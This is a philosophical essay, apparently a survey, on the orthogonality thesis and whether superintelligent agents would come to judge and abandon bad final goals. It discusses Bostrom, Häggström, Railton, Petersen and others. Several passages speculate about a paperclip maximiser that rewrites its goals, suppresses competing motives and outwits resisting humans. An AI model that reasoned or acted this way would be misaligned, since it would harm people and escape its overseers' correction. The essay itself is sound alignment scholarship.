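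The thesis requires only that at least one design exists for a given goal. Arbital mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals can only concern its sensory data. It would be hard to adapt AIXI-tl to the goal of creating huge diamonds in the world around it. This is not a counterexample to the thesis, because a different design might have that goal.

Armstrong shows that the thesis is descriptive by asking what someone who denies it must assert. They must say that there is some goal, G, that no efficient algorithm in the real world could have. It follows that a being with unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design an efficient agent with goal G, and so would a human society that devoted a million years to the project. Neither training nor evolution could produce such an agent. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, but he admits that they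 all follow from the first one, so the list makes the denial more vivid without adding evidence against it. Still, none of the claims is about whether G is worth pursuing, so a critic who has shown only that G is a foolish goal has not yet given a reason to believe any of them.

Arbital also describes how a paperclip maximiser could plan well without having any view about what is good. Let V stand for the ordering people have in mind when they say that one outcome is better than another, whatever that ordering turns out to be. The maximiser has to answer two questions:

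- How many paperclips would result from a given policy?
- Which policy would result in a large number of paperclips?

Both are questions of fact, and an agent can answer them without considering V. It can also choose which questions to investigate by whether the answers would serve its goal. The maximiser, for example, can study electromagnetism because it expects the knowledge to lead to more paperclips.

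Arbital argues that the maximiser need not be thinking about justification at all. When it rewrites its own code, it picks the version that it expects to produce the most paperclips. People who watched it do this would learn something about which programs produce paperclips, but not about which goals are justified. The thesis would seem to lead to relativism if the maximiser instead regarded its ranking of outcomes by the number of paperclips as correct, because such an intelligent agent's failure to see that V is better justified might mean that V is not.

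This account does draw on Hume, but on a different part of his work. Hume observed that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, and he doubted that the second kind could follow from the first alone. According to Arbital, the orthogonality thesis needs only a much weaker idea, that people can settle plain questions of fact without settling what they ought to do. For example, someone can find out whether it is sunny before deciding whether it would be good to go outside. A philosopher who thinks that reason condemns some ends can accept this.

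A critic may still reasonably doubt that an agent could answer factual questions brilliantly and remain indifferent to questions about what is worth doing, but that doubt is about how minds work.

### The argument a critic needs

Since agents can have goals that reason condemns, a critic has to explain why a rational defect in a goal would keep highly intelligent agents from having it. The explanation needs five premises:

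1. Some final goals are rationally defective.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise that these goals are defective.
3. Recognising this would give the agent a motive to drop the goal.
4. That motive would prevail over the agent's other motives.
5. Premises 2 to 4 hold for every possible agent of that intelligence.

It follows that no agent that intelligent has such a goal, at least not for long. We can call this the bridging argument, because it goes from a claim about which goals are contrary to reason to a claim about which agents can exist.

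If any premise after the first is false, some kind of paperclip maximiser may be possible. If premise 2 is false, a brilliant designer of paperclip factories might never notice anything wrong with its goal. If premise 3 is false, it might notice and not care. If premise 4 is false, it might feel drawn to something better, but more strongly to paperclips. Premise 5 is needed because the thesis requires only that a paperclip maximiser be possible, and one unusual design might keep making paperclips even if nearly all other superintelligent agents would stop.

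Critics often state only part of this argument. Dung reports an example from Olle Häggström, who reasons that if there are objective moral truths, and agents can know them, then a superintelligence would know them. If moral judgements also necessarily motivate whoever makes them, the superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. This covers the first three premises, with moral faults in place of rational ones, but not premise 4, because an agent motivated to do one thing can be more strongly motivated to do another.

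An online post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, gives a version of the argument without premise 5. It assumes that there are moral facts and argues that intelligence is causally correlated with having true beliefs, and therefore true moral beliefs. It adds that believing something is wrong is both a very good reason and a strong motive not to do it, and concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. These are claims about tendencies, which have exceptions. The post concedes in a footnote that the argument fails against the weak form of the thesis, on which a paperclip maximiser is one of the possible designs. One reader objected that even the conclusion about what is likely does not follow, since a tendency can be real but too weak to make the result likely.

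It is also unclear which agents premise 1 applies to. Lavin says in his doctoral dissertation that Kantians and Humeans both assume that whatever practical reason requires of one agent, it requires of every conceivable agent. He thinks philosophers may have to give up this assumption and base the demands of morality on something narrower, such as our humanity. If he is right, wanting paperclips for their own sake could be irrational for a human but not for a machine. A critic would then have to show that the goal is defective for the machine as well.

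Premise 1 must also imply that a great many goals are irrational. The thesis covers "more or less any" goal, so a few exceptions would not refute it. Suppose Parfit is right that it is irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays, and that every superintelligent agent would see this and start to care. That would rule out one very peculiar pattern of concern in such agents, but it would not rule out a superintelligent paperclip maximiser.

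Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligent machines that humans design. "Incompleteness" means there are some goals no such machine could have. "Convergence" means all such machines would have one of a small set of goals. He says that incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis. This seems too strict, since his own version also includes the qualifier "more or less any", and one missing goal would hardly matter. But he is right that people who argue about the thesis usually have convergence in mind. Anyone who hopes that superintelligent machines will be safe because they are intelligent needs it to be impossible for them to have nearly all the dangerous goals, not just a few.

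A philosopher whose view falls in grade 4 can condemn enough goals to threaten the thesis. For example, the principle that only valuable things are worth wanting for their own sake rules out paperclips, staples, grains of sand and countless other things at once.

### Where a defender can block the argument

Hume claims that no final goal is rationally better or worse than another. If he is right, premise 1 is false and the bridging argument fails. This reply is convenient for a defender of the orthogonality thesis because it covers every goal at once, without any need to investigate how superintelligent minds would work. But the defender then has to win a very old philosophical dispute and maintain that it isn't irrational to prefer agony on a Tuesday to mild pain on a Wednesday.

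A defender can avoid this cost by rejecting a different premise, since the argument needs all five. Bostrom does this when he declines to say whether Parfit's hedonist is irrational. He claims only that the hedonist could be excellent at prediction and planning while lacking some sensitivity to "objective reason". He also gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, and each can serve as a reply to the bridging argument:

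- Great intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. If the belief that a goal is defective is one of these, premise 2 is false.
- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive such beliefs produce, so that premise 4 is false.
- It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. Premises 2 to 4 would then not hold for every possible agent, and premise 5 would be false.

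Bostrom offers these as possibilities and does not argue for them at length. But a defender who established any one of them would answer the bridging argument while agreeing with Parfit that some ends are irrational.

Hume's claim is also not enough to establish the thesis. In Model B, reason condemns nothing, so nobody can construct the bridging argument, yet superhuman agents can have only one goal. A defender who relies on Hume still needs grounds for thinking that no other kind of obstacle, such as the one Christiano describes, keeps highly intelligent agents from having most goals.

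## Whether intelligence brings correct judgement about ends

According to Premise 2 of the bridging argument, a sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise which final goals are rationally defective. But even if wanting paperclips for their own sake is rationally defective, a very intelligent agent might never find this out. The best reason to think it would find out comes from a comparison with beliefs.

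### The comparison with beliefs

Few people think that a superintelligent agent could believe more or less anything. It could not believe that the Earth is flat, that seven times eight is fifty-four and that iron is lighter than air. An agent with these beliefs would either be bad at reasoning or would soon correct them. If reason can assess ends as well as beliefs, it is puzzling that an agent's ends should be free to vary when its beliefs are not. The argument has four steps:

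1. Highly intelligent agents cannot have just any beliefs.
2. This is because many beliefs are rationally defective, and highly intelligent agents notice rational defects.
3. Many ends are rationally defective too.
4. So highly intelligent agents would notice the defects in those ends.

Critics of the orthogonality thesis offer three reasons to think that intelligence would bring correct judgement about ends. First, they argue that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, as defenders of the thesis often say they easily can, does not show that a superintelligent machine might well be one. It is just as easy to imagine someone who reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which he rejects, yet nobody concludes that a superintelligent machine might well reject evolution. Second, critics see no reason why an agent's reasoning ability should cover means but not ends.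 It would be odd for an agent to reason well about everything except black holes, and it may be just as odd for one to reason well about everything except ends. Third, a machine able to take over the world would know calculus and would know that there cannot be a married bachelor, and nobody learns such truths simply by looking at the world. Critics ask why a machine that can work out these truths could not also work out what is worth wanting.

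### What a false belief costs

A defender of the thesis can reply that step 2 gives the wrong explanation. Intelligent agents have accurate beliefs because false beliefs make their goals harder to achieve. Suppose a paperclip maker can open only one of two mines. The northern mine holds enough iron for 300 paperclips and the southern mine enough for 900. If the maker wrongly believes that the northern mine is richer, it opens that one and makes 600 fewer paperclips.

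Now suppose the maker knows which mine is richer, but falsely believes that paperclips are worth making for their own sake. It opens the southern mine and makes 900 paperclips, which is as many as it could have made, so the false belief does not reduce its output.

On Bostrom's definition of intelligence, the mistake about the mines makes the agent less intelligent, at least in that situation, but the mistake about the value of paperclips does not. Training would also treat the two mistakes differently. If engineers reward a system for each paperclip it makes, the rewards will push it towards accurate beliefs about mines, but never towards the belief that paperclips are worthless. An agent with no beliefs about value at all has failed to notice something, but this does not make its planning worse.

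A critic might object that the maker has lost far more than 600 paperclips, because it has spent all its effort on something worthless. This is true if premise 1 is true, but the maker does not use that standard of loss when it plans, so the loss would not lead it to discover the mistake.

### Truths that serve no goal

The reply explains why an agent would acquire accurate beliefs that are useful to it, but agents that reason well also reach truths that are of no use to them. For example, there are infinitely many primes. An agent that believed they stopped somewhere beyond the largest number it would ever need would make just as many paperclips, but it would be surprising if a superintelligent agent made this mistake. The usual proof requires only multiplying some primes together, adding one and considering what divides the result. An agent that can reason this way when designing a factory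 can also do so when nothing depends on the answer. An engineer would have to damage the agent's general reasoning or add a special mechanism to keep it from understanding the proof.

Humans also show that an ability can develop because it is useful and then lead to truths that are not useful. Natural selection favoured abilities that helped humans' ancestors survive and reproduce, and people now use those abilities to study number theory. Critics of the thesis say that people have also used them to discover that it is irrational to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Whether such an ability leads to truths about ends depends on how similar reasoning about ends is to pure mathematics.

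One difference is that the proof about primes starts from facts about numbers that any engineer relies on, while it is less clear that an argument against making paperclips could start from anything the paperclip maker already accepts. The argument against Garfield, who minds pain more on Mondays, needed the premise that a rational agent's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences. An agent can build mines and factories without using that premise. If every argument about ends needs some premise about what is worth wanting, an agent could make no mistakes in drawing conclusions and still lack the premise it would need to conclude that it should stop making paperclips. Mathematics needs unproved premises too, but practical calculation relies on the most familiar ones. Excellent mathematicians disagree about which axioms to accept when practical calculation does not depend on them,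 as with axioms about very large infinities.

Critics answer that reasoning is more than drawing conclusions from what one already accepts. Someone who had never thought about Parfit's hedonist might consider the case and simply see that the date of a pain does not matter. Perhaps a superintelligent agent would see many such things, but it is unclear whether this kind of insight improves with skill at planning. Sharon Street understood Parfit's example in great detail and still defended the hedonist. Two sets of values can both be fully coherent, and if only their content distinguishes the right one, the values an agent ends up with may depend on the ones it started with. A philosopher can accept this and still believe there are objective truths about what is worth wanting.

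An agent may also be able to discover a truth and never do so. A paperclip maximiser might learn a great deal of moral philosophy to predict or persuade people. It could study the subject as an atheist studies theology, learning what follows from a doctrine without asking whether the doctrine is true. But an agent with enormous resources would need only a tiny fraction of them to consider whether paperclips are worthwhile, and it might come across the answer while looking for something else.

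If there are truths about ends and general reasoning can reach them, the comparison with beliefs therefore gives some reason to expect that highly intelligent agents would often judge ends correctly, though it does not show that they all would.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Some critics think superintelligent machines would be as dangerous as people fear only if their intelligence were more than skill at planning and prediction. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the standard argument for that danger from two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true when read charitably, but that the two use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise concerns what they call general intelligence, which includes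 the abilities humans have and far more of them. The orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the word does change its meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

Müller and Cannon then ask whether a single meaning of intelligence would work in both premises. If that meaning is general intelligence, they doubt the orthogonality thesis, because a generally intelligent agent would be able to reflect on its goals. A human brought up to count grains of sand could think about this goal and give it up. One could object that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, or never do, or never change them as a result, or never act on the change. They reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act on the change. Humans do, but this shows only that intelligence can go together with reflection,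 since humans also sometimes fail to reflect, or reflect and come to the wrong conclusion.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be so dangerous. Programs already play chess and Go better than any human, and they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagines a chess computer that becomes a threat because it realises it could play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer is considering its wider situation as well as chess moves, and they regard the ability to move between narrower and wider views of a problem as a mark of general intelligence. A foot soldier looks for ways to carry out an order, whereas a general also has to decide which battles are worth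 fighting. They ask why a machine that can widen its view like a general would stop before considering whether its goal was a good one.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the question with a superintelligent program whose goal is to win at Go. People who fear such a program suppose it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. Yet they seem to suppose it could not think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this division arbitrary.

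There is a principle behind it, however, which is that the thoughts in the first group help the program to win. When Müller and Cannon's general retreats from one battle, she takes a much wider view than the soldier does, but she still retreats in order to win the war. The program would have many thoughts about ethics for the same reason. It would need to know that stabbing people hurts them and that they resent being conquered, because people who are hurt or conquered fight back. But it might lack the further judgement that it should therefore leave them alone.

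Müller and Cannon suggest that a defender could save the thesis by claiming that any goal is as good as any other, so there is nothing for reflection to discover. They complain that people who warn about AI have neither stated this unassessability claim openly nor justified it. But a defender doesn't need this claim, because a generally intelligent agent might misjudge its goals or never consider whether they are good.

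In Müller and Cannon's argument, a generally intelligent agent must be able to reflect on its goals because they define general intelligence to include that ability. At most, we can expect the agent to use the ability and reach the right answer.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. He would struggle to name any part of intelligence that could not serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent machine would be able to reason about ethics, because a superintelligence by definition surpasses humans in virtually every domain of interest. He also expects that it would sometimes reflect on its final goal, although how often may depend on its design.

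Häggström's main point is that the machine would judge a possible new goal by the goal it already has. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its goal during the comparison is still to make paperclips, so it judges the two goals by which would lead to more paperclips, and that is nearly always its existing goal.

He describes one exception, in which a more powerful machine captures the maximiser and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor can find, unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal. It has reflected on its final goal and changed it without judging that anything was wrong with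 it.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not use some more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that the goal of a machine that did so would never have been to maximise paperclips, but only to make them until it found something worthier. He later admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have paperclips as a stable final goal, which is what his critics deny. His account describes how a paperclip maximiser would think if one could exist, but does not prove that one could.

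Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which a proposition might be "accessible" to a machine: the machine can consider whether it is true, or the machine can come to accept it. A superintelligent machine can consider everything that humans can. But greater intelligence makes it harder to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, since part of being intelligent is avoiding false beliefs. Häggström thinks the same may apply to "killing all humans has negative utility". If "negative utility" means fewer victories at Go, and killing everyone would not reduce them, then the proposition is false, and the Go program rejects it because it is intelligent.

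This helps a defender only if such words have to refer to the agent's own goal. Premise 2 comes up only once premise 1 has been granted, and under premise 1 some goals are defective whatever the agent wants. Anyone who grants that must also grant that "winning at Go is worth killing everyone for" may be false. The point about green cheese then favours the critic, since a machine that is good at avoiding false beliefs might avoid this one. Häggström allows for this possibility, but he is sceptical of objective moral truths and thinks they could govern a machine's conduct only if further contested claims about moral knowledge and motivation were also true.

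### Making good ends part of the definition

If the definition of intelligence can include reflecting on goals, it can also include having good ones. The philosophers Wright and Sparks (2023) propose something close to this in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of what he calls the standard model, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. Designers can rarely say exactly what they want, so Russell proposes machines that try to discover people's objectives and remain uncertain about them.

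Wright and Sparks think that Russell should have gone further, because people sometimes want things that are pointless or bad. Wright and Sparks want machines to judge for themselves which ends are good, and to respond to reasons for adopting them. They write that if a machine does not do what there is good reason to do, "then it isn't really an intelligent machine", however skilled it is.

This definition makes the link between intelligence and good ends necessary, so a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible if paperclips are not worth making. But the definition changes only what people may call the machine. A machine that predicts and plans far better than any human and turns the Earth into paperclips would still be possible, and Bostrom's thesis is about that kind of machine.

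Wright and Sparks recommend a direction for research. They do not claim that skill at planning leads to good ends by itself. If every machine that became good enough at planning also came to recognise which ends are good, designers would have less need to aim for that recognition separately.

### Learning about people and learning about everything else

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Peter Railton (2020) offers evidence for a link between general intelligence and ethical sensitivity that does not depend on a definition. He uses "general intelligence" for the ability to solve open-ended problems, and "ethical sensitivity" for a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. If ethical sensitivity is an extra component that engineers add to a finished intelligence, they could presumably remove it without making the machine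 less intelligent. Railton explores the idea that the two capacities have a common root, so that removing one would seriously damage the other.

His main evidence is about how children learn. Infants depend on adults, so they have to learn to predict them. By nine months they can tell what someone is trying to do from how the person behaves. Later they learn that other people's desires and beliefs can differ from their own, and that beliefs can be false. To predict people accurately, a child has to represent a situation as it is for someone else, and ethical judgement requires this too. Children who understand other minds better also tend to be better at getting on with other children, recognising their needs and handling conflicts.

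Children also learn by relying on others before they know whom to trust. An infant who refused to trust anyone without proof would never have the experiences that show who is reliable. In their second year, children will spontaneously help a stranger finish a task, without being offered a reward. By three or four, they will resist an adult's rule they think is harmful or unfair. Brain imaging, which Railton treats cautiously, suggests that moral judgement relies on a network that people also use to remember events, imagine possible futures and work out what others are thinking.

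Railton also cites research finding that psychopaths have serious problems with attention and impulse control and are bad at foreseeing harmful results, even for themselves, contrary to their popular image as brilliant planners. This suggests that an impaired response to ethical features tends to go with impaired problem-solving, but it does not show whether one causes the other or something else causes both. In a dissertation that discusses Railton's views, Lane draws on research by R. J. R. Blair, whom Railton also cites, to argue that psychopaths' basic problem is a lack of emotion, not a failure of reason. If so, a machine not built to have human emotions might lack moral concern without having a psychopath's other difficulties.

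People with "Machiavellian" personalities, whom Railton himself mentions, are a harder case for a necessary link between intelligence and correct judgement about ends. They exploit others, yet they may be quite intelligent by conventional measures and successful over long periods. Railton replies that exploiting a community is different from building one. In trust games, where one player hands over money and hopes that the other will return a fair share, Machiavellian people tend to choose the selfish strategy. No known human community mostly plays this way, and the communities best at extending their abilities together are the furthest from it. He compares self-driving cars that share what they learn with cars that each use their data only to gain an advantage over the others. The cars that share would learn to drive safely much sooner.

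This is a good reason to think that cooperation helps agents learn, but agents can cooperate without caring about one another for their own sake. A thousand copies of one paperclip maximiser could share all their data because each would expect this to lead to more paperclips. The benefits of sharing would give them no reason to question their shared goal.

Noticing ethically relevant features is also different from judging a final goal. The maximiser might know exactly whom its factories would harm and how badly, which would help it predict who will resist. To judge its goal, it would still have to conclude that the harm makes paperclips not worth pursuing. Railton's definition of sensitivity includes an appropriate response, but Dung's distinction between understanding morality and caring about it suggests that a machine might be able to detect ethically relevant features without being able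 to respond to them appropriately.

Railton calls his evidence suggestive, and says only that ethical sensitivity "could be" a deep feature of highly intelligent systems and "not easily removed" from them. Dung notes that this claim is consistent with a superintelligence that is not moral. Railton's evidence supports the view that intelligence and ethical sensitivity usually go together, at least in agents that learn as humans do, by growing up among others whose help they need.

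### Working out what one's goal is

A machine might also come to judge its goal because the goal it was given is unfinished. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips too small to hold paper, or simulated paperclips. It also leaves open whether an object still counts as a paperclip once there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. Programmers could not answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to work out for itself what its final goal is.

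Petersen argues that a machine can reason about its final goal by using coherence as its standard. This is his answer to a problem he calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason appears to have been its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it has not learned anything. Petersen thinks coherence avoids the dilemma because it is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a machine whose goal both required and forbade paperclips under 20 nanometres long would have to resolve the conflict. A machine that wanted to make paperclips from a material that turned out not to exist would also have to revise its goal.

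So far this is only a demand for consistency. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. To get from coherence to ethics, Petersen adds several claims about what a superintelligent machine would believe:

1. A coherent agent plans on the assumption that its future selves will share its goals. Parfit's hedonist, whose preferences change every Tuesday, cannot do this.
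2. Software can copy and divide itself, so a machine would find no sharp line between its own future self and a separate descendant that carries on its goal.
3. The same connection runs backwards. The machine's human designers are its predecessors, and it carries on goals of theirs. It would therefore ask why they wanted paperclips, and conclude that they wanted useful ones.
4. The designers' goals are connected in turn with those of other people, again without sharp lines. The machine would have to make its goals cohere with everyone's.

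Petersen thinks it plausible that reasoning about one's own goals in light of everyone's is ethical reasoning. A superintelligent machine would be extremely good at it.

The claims about designers and other people are the weak part of the argument. Knowing that one's goals came from someone else does not by itself create a duty to serve that person's purposes, though a machine whose goal is to do what its designers meant may well have to consider their intentions when interpreting its instructions. A woman whose parents raised her to be a doctor can become a musician without contradicting herself. Likewise, the maximiser can want paperclips while knowing that humans want forests. Its goal conflicts with theirs but not with any other goal of its own, so coherence does not require the maximiser to change it.

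Petersen says that each of his claims is plausible but that all of them together are much less so, and he puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He says his argument would not apply to a superintelligence whose goal was simple enough to need no interpretation, such as maximising the number of paperclips, defined by their alloy, shape and range of sizes. People would still be in serious trouble if such a machine were possible, he says, but he is inclined to doubt that it is, since the enormous range of means available to a superintelligence might make the goal itself more complex.

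## Whether judging an end mistaken makes an agent give it up

Suppose a superintelligent paperclip maximiser has discovered that paperclips are not worth making for their own sake. The bridging argument still needs premise 3, that this discovery would give the maximiser a motive to drop its goal, and premise 4, that this motive would prevail over its other motives. Many philosophers who think reason can assess ends also think that recognising a reason is closely connected with being moved by it. But the well-known accounts of that connection by Christine Korsgaard and Michael Smith both allow that an agent can recognise a reason without being moved by it.

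### Reasons and rational agents

In "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), Korsgaard agrees with followers of Hume that a reason for action has to be able to move people, but she thinks they misunderstand what this requires. She holds, in a line Russell quotes, that claims about practical reasons "must be capable of motivating rational persons". Someone who recognises a reason will therefore be moved by it in so far as she is rational, and nobody is rational all the time. Korsgaard says that rage, grief, and physical or mental illness can stop a reason from moving someone.

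Her argument depends on such people being possible, because she replies to followers of Hume that someone indifferent to a supposed reason may simply be irrational. A critic of the orthogonality thesis therefore cannot use her requirement to prove that a superintelligent agent would be moved by every reason it recognised. The requirement implies only that an agent not moved by them would be irrational.

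Korsgaard thinks people can fail to respond even to reasons about means. Suppose a woman wants to be rid of her toothache, knows that a dentist could cure it, has nothing against going, and stays at home. According to Hume, she must not really want to be rid of it, or must want something else more. Korsgaard thinks the woman may want the end, know how to achieve it, and still not be moved to act. She calls this "true irrationality". Korsgaard also imagines a being that can work out which actions would achieve its ends but is not motivated by the result.

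A machine like that would be harmless, because it would know how to build a paperclip factory but never build one. A dangerous maximiser has to be moved by its conclusions about means. A critic might therefore say that it already responds to one kind of reason, and ask why it would ignore reasons about its end. Korsgaard compares being moved by a reason with being convinced by a sound argument. She thinks we need no special psychological mechanism to explain why a rational person acts on a reason, just as we need none to explain why a rational person believes the conclusion of a proof.

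Russell objects that action differs from belief here, because a practical reason has to bring about a change in the world. He compares the problem with fire. If a flame fails to ignite something flammable, we can look for a particular cause, such as damp. But we can also explain how flames ignite dry things, and Korsgaard does not explain how reasons move rational people.

In a machine, the explanation would be how it was engineered. Someone who builds a planner has to connect its conclusions about means to its behaviour, for example by programming it to estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and carry out the plan with the highest estimate. The engineer does not have to connect the program's conclusions about whether paperclips are worthwhile to the way it scores plans. Without that connection, the machine could produce an excellent argument against making paperclips and still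 make them. Korsgaard later argued that being an agent imposes standards on one's ends, which might rule out such a machine, but that claim is different from her 1986 requirement.

Smith places a similar condition on moral judgement in *The Moral Problem*. Someone who judges that it is right to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational, perhaps because her will is weak. Smith also defends the Humean theory of motivation, and Bostrom cites him as one of its recent defenders. Smith can hold both views because he thinks a belief can give rise to a desire. When a rational person comes to believe that she would want something if she were fully rational, she will tend to start wanting it, since her attitudes would otherwise be incoherent.

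Even if the Humean theory of motivation is right that no belief can move an agent without a desire, the belief that paperclips are worthless might give a paperclip maximiser a desire to stop making them. But Smith expects this only of practically rational agents, and part of being practically rational, in his sense, is adjusting one's desires to such beliefs. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is skill at prediction and planning, which does not include this adjustment, so an agent can be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense and practically irrational in Smith's.

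A person can fail to act on a judgment about what is right and still plan well. A man may be convinced that eating meat is wrong and still competently plan a dinner around a joint of beef. A critic could point out that the failures Korsgaard and Smith have in mind usually make people worse at planning too. Someone too depressed to do what she thinks right may also be unable to organise a holiday. But the machine with the missing connection would have no illness or weak will to interfere with its other work.

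Other philosophers accept an even looser connection between reasons and motives. According to *Reason and Practical Regret*, most "externalists" think an agent can have a binding reason to do something she cannot be motivated to do. If they are right, premise 3 is even harder to defend.

### Bostrom's ways of doing without Hume

Bostrom gives three ways the orthogonality thesis could still be true if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, and they differ in how much a defender must assume.

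An agent with strong enough standing desires could be somewhat motivated by a reason and still act against it, which would make premise 4 false. This is the most familiar case, because people often do what they think they should not. It also lets the defender grant premises 1 to 3. Suppose every agent that judges its goal worthless acquires some motive to drop it. As long as that motive has limited strength, a designer could in principle give the agent a stronger desire for paperclips. A critic would have to show that the motive always outweighs the agent's other desires, which is a much stronger claim than most philosophers who connect judgement with motivation accept.

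A defender who grants premise 3 must accept, however, that no agent could make the judgement and still care only about paperclips, because the judgement would necessarily produce some motive. The agent would have at least two motives, and it might satisfy both when that meant giving up few paperclips, for instance by leaving one forest standing where there was hardly any iron. But an agent that can rewrite itself might act on its stronger desire by removing the weaker motive, or by avoiding the line of thought that produces it.

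Bostrom suggests that a highly intelligent agent might still lack the motivating beliefs, which concerns premise 2. If so, a defender of the orthogonality thesis can even accept that anyone who truly believed a goal to be worthless would drop it.

Bostrom's remaining suggestion is a mind so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. Such a mind would make premise 5 false, but the suggestion is hard to interpret. A system that predicts the world extremely well must contain something that keeps track of the world, and it is natural to call that a belief. Bostrom allows for this difficulty by using the more neutral phrase "optimization process". It is easier to accept a more modest version, in which the system has something like beliefs about iron and factories but nothing like beliefs about what is worth doing.

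Bostrom also supposes that there are objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would comprehend them, and that anyone who fully comprehends them is necessarily motivated to act accordingly. Even then, an agent might have impeccable instrumental rationality but lack a faculty needed for full comprehension, in which case premise 2 is false. Or it might lack some other faculty that is part of "rationality proper". If that faculty is the capacity to be moved by what it recognises, premise 3 is false.

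A colour-blind physicist can measure the wavelength of a light and predict that other people will call it red. Similarly, an agent that cannot understand moral facts might be able to predict which acts people will condemn. A critic can reply that people's moral beliefs influence what they do, so an agent that did not really understand those beliefs might predict behaviour less well in unfamiliar situations. A machine trying to outwit humanity would fail if it made many mistakes of this kind.

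The critic may be right that the machine would lose some predictive skill, but it can learn what people believe and how they will react without sharing their beliefs. Bostrom adds that an agent could be superintelligent without having full instrumental rationality in every domain, so a modest weakness in predicting saints would not matter. The serious disagreement is about whether a very capable mind can have one of these faculties without the other. Railton's evidence about children suggests that in humans they develop together. Bostrom says only that an agent could have one and lack the other, and does not describe how to build such an agent.

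### Häggström's three conditions

Häggström asks what it would take for moral facts to stop a machine whose only goal is to win at Go. In his first, easy case, the machine could surely work out that killing all humans would involve many violations of the Ten Commandments. It could also work out that killing them would reduce the world's total pleasure minus suffering. The machine can check both statements, and its likely reaction to either is that it cares about winning at Go, not about commandments or pleasure.

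The critic needs a truth that the machine could not shrug off in this way. Häggström thinks the most promising hope is that three claims hold together:

- Moral realism: there is an objectively true morality.
- Knowability, which he calls "moral cognitivism": any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what that morality is.
- Moral internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what the true morality is must act in accordance with it.

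He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He concedes that if it holds, we should expect a superintelligent paperclip maximiser to abandon its goal, unless maximising paperclips is in fact morally right.

The conditions correspond roughly to the bridging argument, with moral faults in place of rational ones. Realism provides the moral facts for premise 1. Knowability partly supports premise 2, although an agent that can learn a moral fact may never do so. Häggström's internalism covers premises 3 and 4, because the agent has to act on its moral knowledge, not merely feel inclined to. It also applies to every sufficiently intelligent agent, as premise 5 requires. Both features make it much stronger than what philosophers usually call internalism, which is only the view that a moral judgement brings some motivation.

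At Stuart Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström also describes possibilities between the Tall Order and the orthogonality thesis. As a machine revises its final goal, the goal can be pictured as moving through the space of all possible goals until it settles. If the orthogonality thesis is true, it could settle almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, every machine ends up with the one goal that morality prescribes. But there might also be a moderate number of places to settle, so that whether a machine ended up with a decent goal would depend on the goal it began with. Premises 3 and 4 could partly succeed in this way, with reflection changing many goals but not leading every machine to the same one.

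### Understanding morality without caring about it

Dung thinks that critics who appeal to a superintelligence's moral ability have misunderstood the orthogonality thesis, because moral reasoning is an ability and not a goal. A superintelligence might answer questions about what one ought to do better than anyone else, and write excellent papers on ethics, while caring only about paperclips.

In a summary of his article, Dung gives an example from Scott Aaronson that seems to favour the critics. Few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception, but most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. Perhaps their intelligence helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. But these people already cared about others, and some were in danger. The example supports the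 view, which Hume accepted, that understanding can direct human concern, but it is little evidence about an agent with no such concern.

Internalism is supposed to close this gap between understanding and caring. Dung considers a strong version, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. He notes that many philosophers accept only a conditional version, on which this holds if the person is psychologically normal, is practically rational, or meets some other condition. Smith holds a view of this kind. A superintelligence might not meet the condition, and even if it did, other motives could outweigh the moral one on many internalist views. To make his task harder, Dung assumes the strong version is true.

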